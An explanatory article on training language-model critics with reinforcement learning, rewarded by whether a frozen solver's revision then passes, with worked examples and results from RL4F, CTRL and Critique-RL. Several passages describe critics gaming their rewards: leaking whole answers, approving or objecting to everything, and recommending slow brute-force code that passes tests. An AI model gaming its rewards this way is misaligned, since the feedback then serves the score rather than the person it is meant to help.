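# Training critic models by whether their feedback helps another model improve

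## What is a critic model, and how can it be trained by its usefulness?

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's answer to a task and writes feedback on it. The other model, the solver, then reads the feedback and tries the task again. Since at least 2023, researchers have trained critics on the outcome of that second try. If the solver does well, the critic receives a reward, and training makes that kind of feedback more likely. This method judges feedback by whether better answers tend to follow it, so researchers don't have to define good feedback in advance.

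### The loop of critique and revision

The solver receives a task, x, and writes a first attempt, y₀. The critic receives the task and the attempt and writes a critique, c. The solver then receives all three and writes a revision, y₁. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) describes the loop this way and calls the solver the "actor"; other papers call it the generator, policy or student. The loop can also run again, with y₁ as the new attempt. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025), the critic ends each critique with an overall judgment, correct or incorrect, and the loop stops once the judgment is "correct".

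Critiques vary a lot in length. The ones that Xie and colleagues print contain a paragraph or two of analysis and several suggestions. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a one-sentence critique. A plan for putting soap in a dishwasher leaves out a step, and the critique is that one cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it. This critique gives enough information to fix the plan but does not rewrite it.

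A small programming task shows the range. Suppose x asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the solver's first attempt is this:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The function sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the second item from the end. On [1, 2, 3] it correctly returns 2. On [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so it returns 5 when it should return 3. The bug appears only when the largest value occurs more than once, so a small set of tests could easily miss it.

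One possible critique is a bare verdict: "This function is incorrect." Another is a diagnosis: "This function is incorrect. Sorting keeps duplicates, so if the largest value appears twice, the second item from the end is the same value again. Try [5, 5, 3]." A third says "This function is incorrect, use this instead" and supplies a whole program:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]
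```

Here `set` removes the duplicates before the sort. A good solver might produce a correct revision after any of these, though it has to find the bug itself after the bare verdict and only has to copy after the replacement program.

### Other things called critics

In reinforcement learning, "critic" had another meaning long before language models wrote feedback, and that meaning is still in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a value network, a second network that estimates, at each point in a text, how much reward is still to come. Training code often calls this network the critic. It outputs a number, which might be 0.3 halfway through writing `sorted(nums)`. The training algorithm uses that number as a baseline, and the solver never receives it.

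Both kinds of critic can appear in one experiment. Xie and colleagues first tried to train their critic model with an algorithm that needs a value network, which acted as a second critic by estimating the critic model's expected reward. The estimates were unstable, so they switched to GRPO, which doesn't use a value network.

A reward model is closer to a critic model because it looks at the whole answer, but it returns only a score. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes reward models, which assign a single number based on how well a response fits human preferences, from language-model judges, which reason about a response and then return 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A verifier that returns only this verdict is useful for choosing among finished answers. The verdict shows a solver that something is wrong with the second-largest function,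 but not that the problem is how it handles duplicates.

Critic models overlap with verifiers and reward models. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses the term "generative verifiers" for models that write critiques or judgments as text, and some reward models also write a critique before giving a score. Xie and colleagues treat that critique as a by-product because it is meant to improve the score, not to guide a revision.

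The case for giving feedback in words rather than as a single number goes back at least to *REFINER*, in which Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) argued that it is unclear how one number could capture different kinds of reasoning error. Their critic wrote short remarks such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". With its help, GPT-3.5 improved from 67.1% to 70.6% on a set of math word problems, a modest gain that required no retraining of GPT-3.5.

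### Training in outline

A language model contains a very large number of values, called weights, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Training changes the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. Researchers collect inputs paired with finished outputs and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce those outputs. For a critic, the input is a task and an attempt at it, and the output is a critique that a person or program has already written. Paul and colleagues trained their critic entirely in this way. They automatically introduced errors into correct reasoning steps and paired each altered step with a description of the error.

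Models are sometimes fine-tuned on critiques to make them better at solving problems, rather than to train a critic. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) did this with 7-billion-parameter models, using 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. Their version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% for the best version trained to imitate answers. After training, the model answered questions alone, with no second model and no revision.

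Imitation has an obvious gap for anyone who does want a critic: nothing in it checks whether a solver can use the critique. Reinforcement learning fills that gap by letting the model write its own outputs and scoring the results. The usual technique is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Lambert reduces the update to a product of two parts:

change in weights ∝ (how good the output was) × (the direction that makes this output more probable)

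The output becomes more likely next time if the first part is positive, and less likely if it is negative. So when the critic writes the duplicates diagnosis and the solver then fixes the function, the update makes similar critiques more likely for similar attempts, without anyone needing to write the diagnosis beforehand.

Researchers usually begin with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, because there is little to reinforce in a model that can't yet write a readable critique. Xi and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write the critiques for the imitation stage, then filtered them by whether the resulting revision was correct.

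The basic set-up trains only the critic. The solver is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. Akyürek and colleagues froze their solver, GPT-3, because it was more than 200 times the size of their critic and they treated it as a model that outsiders could query but not retrain. Freezing the solver also makes results easier to interpret, because if the same solver succeeds more often at the same revisions, the likely cause is better critiques.

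### Counting repairs and damage

Revision can also turn a right first attempt into a wrong one. The correction rate is how often a wrong attempt becomes right after revision, and the regression rate is how often a right attempt becomes wrong. Some papers divide both counts by all attempts, while others divide corrections by the number of initially wrong attempts and regressions by the number of initially right ones.

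The choice matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these changes for open-weight models that revised their own answers without a separate critic. Two of the settings are useful to compare: Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions).

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
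| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong, then right | 381 | 122 |
| Right, then wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Correction rate, wrong attempts only | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Correction rate, all attempts | 28.9% | 3.7% |
| Regression rate, right attempts only | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Regression rate, all attempts | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Net change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired the same share of its wrong answers and damaged a much smaller share of its right ones, yet it came out behind. It had few wrong answers to repair and a great many right ones to damage. With A as the share of attempts that were right at first, and with both rates taken on the narrower base, Zhang's formula is:

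net change = (1 − A) × correction rate − A × regression rate

The smaller model's starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school arithmetic, so part of its gain may reflect a poor first attempt more than skill at revising. Either way, if a solver is already 90% accurate, a critic that fixes a third of its errors will still lower its accuracy if the feedback also leads it to replace 4% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

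The denominators of these rates are easy to mix up. Xie and colleagues describe their correction rate as a fraction of the initially wrong solutions, but their figures add up only as shares of all attempts. In one of their tests, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with no critic training critiqued its own programs for competition problems, and its success rate rose from 7.88% to 8.36%. Programs that went from wrong to right made up 2.30% of all attempts, and programs that went from right to wrong made up 1.82%. Since only 7.88% of the programs were right at first, the model broke about 23% of those.

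### Why train a critic at all?

The simplest critic is the solver itself, prompted to check its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on then-current models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review, without any outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look relevant to the question.

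Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced several of these to the use of the answer key. When they used the key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy can't fall in this setup, because the model never revises a correct answer. Without the key, the model has to decide which answers to leave alone, and they concluded that the models lacked this judgment.

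The "cannot" in their title now looks too strong as a general claim. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran similar tests on newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The most consistent gains came on logic puzzles in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on these, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. But on a set of harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and made another 13.25% wrong, so the extra pass did not improve its accuracy. In Zhang's wider survey of 29 open-weight models, automatic revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

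Self-correction works best when the model can tell a good answer from a bad one, and is unreliable otherwise. Training a separate critic is an attempt to supply that judgment, along with advice on what to change.

People could supply it too, but they are expensive. One summarization dataset that Akyürek and colleagues used had 14,230 training examples with critiques from crowd workers, but their planning dataset had only 253. They also point out that people can't keep up with a model that produces outputs rapidly. A stronger model can write the critiques instead, but Xi and colleagues object that this is also costly, and that the examples are often quite unlike what the critic in training would write. The solver's own success costs much less to collect. For the second-largest function, it takes one more attempt and a run of the tests.

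### What the three critiques earn

The simplest usefulness reward is 1 if the revision y₁ passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. If the solver reads one of the three critiques and then produces a correct function, the reward is 1 whether that critique was the bare verdict, the diagnosis, or the replacement program. Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the first attempt's score, so that the critic is rewarded only for a change. Here the first attempt scored 0, so the reward is still 1 for each critique.

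It therefore takes repeated trials to distinguish the critiques, because they will not succeed equally often. If, to use invented numbers, the solver fixes the function 3 times in 10 after the bare verdict, 8 times in 10 after the diagnosis and 10 times in 10 after the replacement program, the average rewards are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Training would favor the diagnosis over the bare verdict, as intended, but it would favor the replacement program most. This problem, in which the critic hands over the solution, is known as answer leakage.

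A critic's reward can come from other sources. One is human labels, where people write or rate critiques, as they did for OpenAI's CriticGPT. A human rater may well prefer the diagnosis to both alternatives, whatever the solver does next. Another source is the correct verdict. Xi and colleagues define a reward of 1 when the critic correctly judges whether the first attempt is right, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't require the solver to revise anything. All three critiques call the function incorrect, so all three earn 1, and so would a critique that called it incorrect but blamed the wrong line.

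The third source is the solver's later success. A critique that blames the wrong line will usually get less reward here, though it can still get the full reward if the solver finds the real bug on its own when it looks again. Researchers can also combine these sources. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in pairs of images and text, rewards its critic for scoring correct drafts high and incorrect ones low. The critic also gets +1 when a frozen solver's revision corrects a wrong answer, −1 when the revision changes the answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

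## How does the solver's success become a training signal for the critic?

RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback) is an early version of this training. In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues used it to train T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, as a critic to repair the outputs of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion. GPT-3 was frozen and received each critique in an ordinary prompt.

Each of three tasks had its own critic: planning everyday activities, summarizing a passage to answer a question about it, and putting 3 to 12 words in alphabetical order. Each critic began with supervised fine-tuning. For plans and summaries, it imitated critiques that people had written. For the word lists, a program introduced errors into correctly sorted lists and described them, so a list that had lost "mug" came with the critique "The word mug is missing."

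Policy-gradient training then rewarded the critic according to how close GPT-3's revision came to a reference answer. For plans and summaries, closeness was measured with ROUGE, which scores how many words and word sequences two texts share. For lists, it was 1 minus the fraction of the list that still needed editing.

| Source of the critique | Plans (ROUGE-1) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Lists sorted correctly |
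|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text: "Improve the answer." | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9% |
| Supervised critic | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9% |
| RL4F critic | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9% |

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first attempt, but only 38.9% after advice from the supervised critic. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors in the critic's training data were unlike the errors GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 66.1% without any new critiques to imitate, so the critic did learn something from the reward. But the finished critic barely beat the fixed text, with only two more lists sorted correctly in a test set of 1,000.

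ROUGE also measures correctness only loosely. GPT-3 wrote in one summary that a girl was too shy to ask a boy named Jeffery on a date, when in the story Jeffery was the shy one. The critique was that the summary left out Jeffery's wish to ask her. GPT-3 added a sentence about that but kept the false claim, so the revision contradicted itself. A revision like this can still score higher on ROUGE because it shares more words with the reference.

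### CTRL: writing the first critiques with the test results in view

Programs can be checked more strictly with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. In 2025 Xie and colleagues built CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning) around such tests. The critic and the frozen solver both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Model size seems to matter. In trials before any training, critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model made a solver of the same size solve a third fewer problems, even though the critic could see test results. When both models had 32 billion parameters, the solver solved 50% more.

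The training problems came from TACO, a collection of problems from competitive programming sites. Xie and colleagues removed malformed problems and any that overlapped with their benchmarks, which left 18,820.

Training began with imitation, as usual, and they got the critiques to imitate by letting the model cheat. The solver attempted each problem, the tests ran, and a template turned the result into a hint:

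- If every test passed, the hint recommended short, positive feedback.
- If every test failed, it recommended telling the solver to start again.
- If some tests failed, it gave an input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If the program crashed, it gave the offending code and the error message.

For the second-largest function, the hint would give the input [5, 5, 3], the expected output 3 and the actual output 5, which makes the diagnosis about duplicates fairly easy to write. Xie and colleagues instructed the model not to mention the hint and threw out critiques that did.

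They then fine-tuned the critic on the problem, the attempt and the critique, with the hint removed. The critic therefore had to learn to produce, from the code alone, the critiques that the original model had written with access to the test results. The finished critic isn't given test results at test time either.

### The objective and its gradient

After this warm start, the critic writes its own critiques and the solver's revisions determine the reward. Take one task x and one first attempt y₀. Let Q(c) be the probability that the critic writes critique c, which depends on the critic's weights, θ. Let π(y₁ | x, y₀, c) be the probability that the frozen solver then writes revision y₁, and let R(y₁) be 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The chance of success after a given critique is

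s(c) = Σ π(y₁ | x, y₀, c) × R(y₁), summed over all possible revisions

and the critic's objective is the average of that chance over the critiques it might write:

J(θ) = Σ Q(c) × s(c), summed over all possible critiques

Training averages this again over many problems and attempts. In the invented example from earlier, the solver's success rate was 0.3 with the bare verdict, 0.8 with the diagnosis and 1.0 with the replacement program. A critic that writes these 50%, 40% and 10% of the time has J = 0.15 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.57. If it wrote the diagnosis 50% of the time and the bare verdict 40%, J would be 0.62. Training adjusts θ to produce shifts like this.

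The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. Only Q depends on θ, since the solver's weights are frozen, so

∇J(θ) = Σ s(c) × ∇Q(c)

No one can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible critiques. But calculus gives ∇Q(c) = Q(c) × ∇log Q(c), and substituting that turns the sum into an average over critiques that the critic itself writes:

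∇J(θ) = average of R(y₁) × ∇log Q(c)

Here the critic samples c, and the solver samples y₁ after reading it. The formula is an average, so trainers can estimate it from samples. The critic writes a critique, the solver revises its program, and the trainers run the tests and make the critique more probable in proportion to the reward. The solver's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, so the trainers need only its revised program and can use a model behind a commercial interface as the solver.

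### Why the estimate is noisy

Each sample in that average depends on two random draws, the critic's critique and the solver's response to it, and either can be good or bad. In one of the alphabetization examples from Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-3 had changed "unjust" to "injustice" while sorting. The critique correctly pointed this out, but GPT-3 returned the same list, so the critique earned the same reward as a useless one would have.

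In the invented example above, the reward is 1 with probability 0.57, so its variance is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245. Differences in quality between the three critiques account for 0.076 of that. The other 0.169, more than two-thirds, comes from luck, since the solver can succeed on one attempt and fail on another after reading the same critique.

A single critique and a single revision provide very weak evidence about which critiques are good. Xie and colleagues make this point with a formula in which the variance grows with the number of possible critiques multiplied by the number of possible programs. The formula is hard to take literally, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however many programs the solver could write.

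The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected result, so that the update depends only on how much better or worse the actual result was. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind RL4F, gets its baseline from a value network. Xie and colleagues abandoned PPO when developing CTRL. The value network had to predict, partway through a critique, whether the solver would write a working program. They think its estimates were unstable because a critique works or fails as a whole, which makes it difficult to credit particular parts of it.

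PPO had worked well enough for RL4F, perhaps because its critics had an easier job. They could write at most 20 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task, while CTRL's limit was 768. RL4F's rewards also gave partial credit, whereas CTRL gives 0 to a program that fails even one test.

### Comparing critiques of the same attempt

CTRL's replacement for PPO was GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The critic writes a group of critiques for the same attempt, the solver revises once after each, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each critique then gets an advantage:

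advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the second-largest function, and only one leads to a revision that passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The successful critique's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and the others are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the successful critique an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

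The update raises the probability of every token in the successful critique, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, with a weight of 0.58. Within the successful critique, the sentence that identified the bug gets the same weight as the polite opening. CTRL's full objective also limits the size of each update and penalizes the critic for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

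This calculation divides by 4 inside the standard deviation, as *ClawGym II* (2026) does in its definition of GRPO. Dividing by 3, the other common convention, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

When critiques are compared only within a group, a mediocre critique of an easy problem no longer outscores an excellent critique of a hard one. The solver's luck still affects the scores. Suppose a group contains the bare verdict, which leads to success 30% of the time, and the diagnosis, which does so 80% of the time. There is a 6% chance that the solver succeeds with the verdict and fails with the diagnosis, and the update then favors the worse critique. The reverse happens 56% of the time, so training should still favor better critiques if there are enough groups.

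When all four revisions pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the critic learns nothing from the reward for that attempt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups" and notes that they are common when a prompt is very easy or very hard. CTRL used groups of eight. If each revision has a 50% chance of passing, fewer than 1% of such groups are silent. If the chance is 5%, about 66% are silent, and at 1%, about 92% are.

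Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it concentrates training on attempts where the critique makes a difference. That seems right for an attempt that was already correct and that the solver would leave alone whatever the critic wrote. It is less helpful for a hard problem that needs an unusually good critique, because the critic receives no credit for coming close. The critic has to happen to write a critique that works before it can learn to write more like it, and the warm start makes this more likely.

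Xi and colleagues later compared the two algorithms on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their version of CTRL, which used GRPO, beat a PPO critic modeled on the earlier Retroformer method by 0.07 to 2.4 percentage points across all three main benchmarks and both model sizes. GRPO therefore seems better, though PPO was workable. They also found that rewarding only the revision left the critic's verdicts weak.

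### What CTRL gained with its own base model

The main test used CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, and the solver was the same frozen Qwen2.5-Coder model. Xie and colleagues averaged the results for the main comparisons over five random seeds. The last two columns give shares of all attempts.

| Feedback to the solver | Solved | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
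| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL after supervised stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
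| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The supervised critic was trained on thousands of critiques based on real test results, but the solver did no better with its critiques than with the untrained model's. Its critiques led the solver to repair more programs, but also to break about 38% of the programs that had been correct. This is probably because the critic learned to imitate confident descriptions of bugs without having the test results that justified them.

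Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the supervised critic's score. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from repairing more incorrect ones. So although the critic was rewarded for successful revisions, much of what it learned was to avoid spoiling correct work. After one round, the solver did as well with the CTRL critic, which couldn't see the test results, as it had with an untrained critic that could.

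Further rounds helped, though by less each time. The score was 14.18% after two rounds, and the fourth and fifth rounds together added only about one point. After five rounds, the score was still well above those for self-critique (9.21%) and GPT-4o as the critic (12.48%) over the same number of rounds. CTRL's training included only single rounds.

The score slightly more than doubled, which Xie and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 106.1%. That percentage is high in large part because the starting score was low. Five in six problems remained unsolved, and the gains on easier benchmarks were small. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round of CTRL raised the score from 30.54% to 33.21%, while self-critique raised it to 32.14%. On MBPP+, which tests basic programming, the score rose from 77.83% to 78.84%.

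CTRL's critiques also led the solver to rewrite more of the program than self-critique did. On CodeContests, the average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.313 with CTRL and 0.482 with self-critique, where 1 means identical code.

Some of those rewrites were slow. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of the solver's first attempts timed out, compared with 8.93% of its attempts after a critique from GPT-4o and 16.61% after a critique from CTRL. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to CTRL leading to "more comprehensive solutions" that take longer to run, but one of their sample critiques suggests an explanation less favorable to CTRL.

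In that example, the task was to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program scanned the string once for each condition and added the two counts, so it double-counted substrings that met both conditions. Subtracting the overlap would have fixed the error. The critique mentioned the overlap but recommended checking every substring with nested loops. This gives the right answer and is fine for short strings, but it is far slower than the original scan on long ones.

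One example can't explain the whole increase in timeouts, but one would expect this reward to encourage such advice. A slow program that passes gets the same reward as a fast one, and brute force is often the safest way to get a correct answer. Trading speed for correctness did help on the benchmark. Assuming every timeout was scored as a failure, about 40% of the programs that finished in time were correct after CTRL's critiques, compared with 34% of the first attempts.

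### What it costs to score a critique

Fine-tuning on a stored critique requires only the critic, but rewarding a new critique also requires the solver to write at least one complete new attempt and something to check it. Xie and colleagues sampled four first attempts for each of their 18,820 problems and eight critiques for each attempt, and went through the data twice. They therefore needed about 1.2 million critiques, and the solver had to write as many revised programs, which were then run through the tests.

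Silent groups waste part of this work. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until mixed groups fill the batch. Another approach keeps sampling for a single prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance of success. That is 3 samples when p is 0.5, about 20 when p is 0.05, and about 100 when p is 0.01. For a critic, each sample requires a critique, a revision and a check.

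The solver can also revise several times after the same critique, which makes the critique's score less noisy but takes more compute. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained 14-billion-parameter critics for mathematics and averaged the results of eight revisions per critique. If a critique works 80% of the time, a single revision scores it as either 0 or 1, while the average of eight will usually be much closer to 0.8. This takes up to 64 revisions for every first attempt, so a training step with 128 first attempts could require 8,192 revisions before one update.

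To reduce computation, Tang and colleagues ran the first 600 steps without revisions and rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. They added revisions for the last 300 steps, and still list the amount of computation as a limitation of the method.

Freezing the solver saves some compute because it only generates text and needs no updates. But it has to stay available throughout training. *ProCrit* runs its frozen solver as a separate service, which receives the critic's feedback and returns a revision for scoring.

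## Does rewarding successful revision teach the critic to tell right from wrong?

On the evidence so far, rewarding successful revision teaches the critic only a little about telling right from wrong. Usefulness training made CTRL's critic much less likely to spoil a correct program but barely improved its verdicts. Xie and colleagues scored verdicts with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged the scores for programs that passed and programs that failed. The untrained model scored 61.2, the supervised critic 68.6, and the critic after usefulness training 69.1. Usefulness training raised the score for one group of programs by almost four points and lowered the score for the other by more than two.

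So nearly all the improvement in judgment came from imitation, and a critic can apparently learn to do less damage without judging much better. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., ICLR 2026) investigates why.

### Too cautious or too eager

They began with small experiments on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B for both the critic and the solver. They first trained the solver to follow critiques, then froze it. If R(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the three usefulness rewards they tried were:

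- **Correctness:** R(y₁), whether the revision is right.
- **Change:** R(y₁) − R(y₀), which is 1 for a repair, −1 for damage and 0 otherwise.
- **Correction:** 1 if a wrong attempt becomes right, 0.2 if a right attempt stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

With the first two rewards, the solver changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones during training, but it hardly got better at fixing wrong answers. The critic's feedback had become too cautious and mostly encouraged the solver to keep its answer. With the correction reward, the solver fixed more wrong answers, but the critic suggested changes too readily, and the solver kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong attempts and worse at judging the other kind.

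Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rewards depend on the solver's answers and not on the critic's judgment. That seems right, but it takes some arithmetic to explain why the critics erred in opposite directions.

### Three rewards that are almost one

All the critiques in a group address the same first attempt, so that attempt's reward, R(y₀), is the same for all of them. Suppose the attempt is right, and the solver's revision is still right with three of the critiques but wrong with the fourth. The correctness reward gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the change reward gives 0, 0, 0 and −1. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, both rewards give the first three critiques an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth an advantage of −1.73. Even without groups, subtracting R(y₀) would affect only the noise in the gradient and not its average, because R(y₀) doesn't depend on the critique.

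The correction reward gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The distances from the mean and the standard deviation are both a fifth as large, so GRPO's advantages are again 0.58 and −1.73. If the first attempt is wrong, the correction reward equals the correctness reward. So with GRPO, all three rewards train the critic in the same way.

Xi and colleagues used a different algorithm for Critique-RL, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). It subtracts the average reward of the other critiques in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this is the same as GRPO without the division, up to a constant factor. The 0.2 does matter with RLOO, because the advantages are 0.33 and −1 with the first two rewards but 0.07 and −0.2 with the third. What happens to right attempts therefore influences training only a fifth as much under the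 third reward.

To see how this affects a critic, suppose that 66% of first attempts are right, which was the 3-billion-parameter solver's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K. Suppose also that the solver keeps any attempt the critic approves. If the critic objects, the solver fixes 20% of wrong attempts and breaks 30% of right ones (both figures are invented). The table shows the average reward for three possible critics, alongside a separate verdict reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

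| Reward | Always approves | Always objects | Always judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Change | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Correction | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Verdict | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

A critic that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones gets the most reward by approving everything under the first two rewards and by objecting to everything under the third. Xi and colleagues saw milder forms of both failures. Changing the weight on right attempts only changes which of the two mistakes loses less reward.

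The critic has little reason to improve its judgment under the correctness reward, as the last column shows. Perfect verdicts score only 0.07 higher than approving every answer, because spotting a wrong answer is rewarded only when the solver then fixes it. Under the verdict reward, the difference is 0.34, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the solver happens to succeed.

The choice of weights can matter more when a group contains different first attempts. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained Qwen3.5 models to revise their own answers to science questions after stock feedback that opposed, questioned or supported the answer. Each group mixed right and wrong first answers to the same question, so R(y₀) no longer canceled within it. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% across three benchmarks before training and 45.0% after training that rewarded only the final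 answer. It averaged 50.1% when training used separate rewards for correcting a wrong answer, changing a right answer to a wrong one, keeping a right answer and failing to fix a wrong one. The study did not train a critic, however.

### Verdicts first, then usefulness

Critique-RL trains the critic's judgment directly before it asks for useful advice. Let V(c) be the verdict reward for critique c. After the usual supervised start, Stage I maximizes the average of

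V(c) − β × (drift from the supervised critic)

and Stage II maximizes the average of

R(y₁) + β₁ × V(c) − β₂ × (drift from the Stage I critic)

Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the critic's probabilities have moved from the earlier version's. Training uses the solver's revisions only in Stage II, where the verdict reward and the drift penalty keep the critic from losing what it has learned.

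β₁ sets the reward for a correct verdict, and the paper gives two values for it, 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. If the critic calls the second-largest function correct and the solver finds the duplicates bug anyway, the critique earns 1 under either value. A critique with the right verdict but a failed revision earns 0.2 or 0.9, so at the higher value a correct verdict alone earns nearly as much as a successful revision. Xi and colleagues say the results are insensitive to β₁, but they tried only values from 0.88 to 0.92, which is far too narrow a range to show that.

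A verdict reward has weaknesses of its own. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to check generated images, reports that a critic can earn a high reward by guessing or following superficial patterns. In mathematics, *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that a critique that reaches the right verdict through faulty steps earns as much as a sound one. An example from Xi and colleagues shows the limits of verdict training. After Stage I, the critic catches an error but gives poor advice, and the revision is also wrong. After Stage II, it catches the same error and its suggestion leads to the right answer.

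The main experiments trained critics on three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's results on two of them, MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). The lower rows show results with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Critic | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
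| Supervised only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Without Stage I | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Without Stage II | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage II without verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Stage II with change reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Stage II with correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

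On MATH, Critique-RL's verdicts were 13.5 points more accurate than CTRL's, but the solver's final accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. Zhang points out that spotting a wrong answer and predicting a useful revision are different tasks, and a solver that can't do a problem may get it wrong again however clear the criticism is. The gap in final accuracy was wider on GSM8K, where the solver reached 75.9% with Critique-RL and 70.6% with CTRL, or 87.7% and 81.4% with 7-billion-parameter models.

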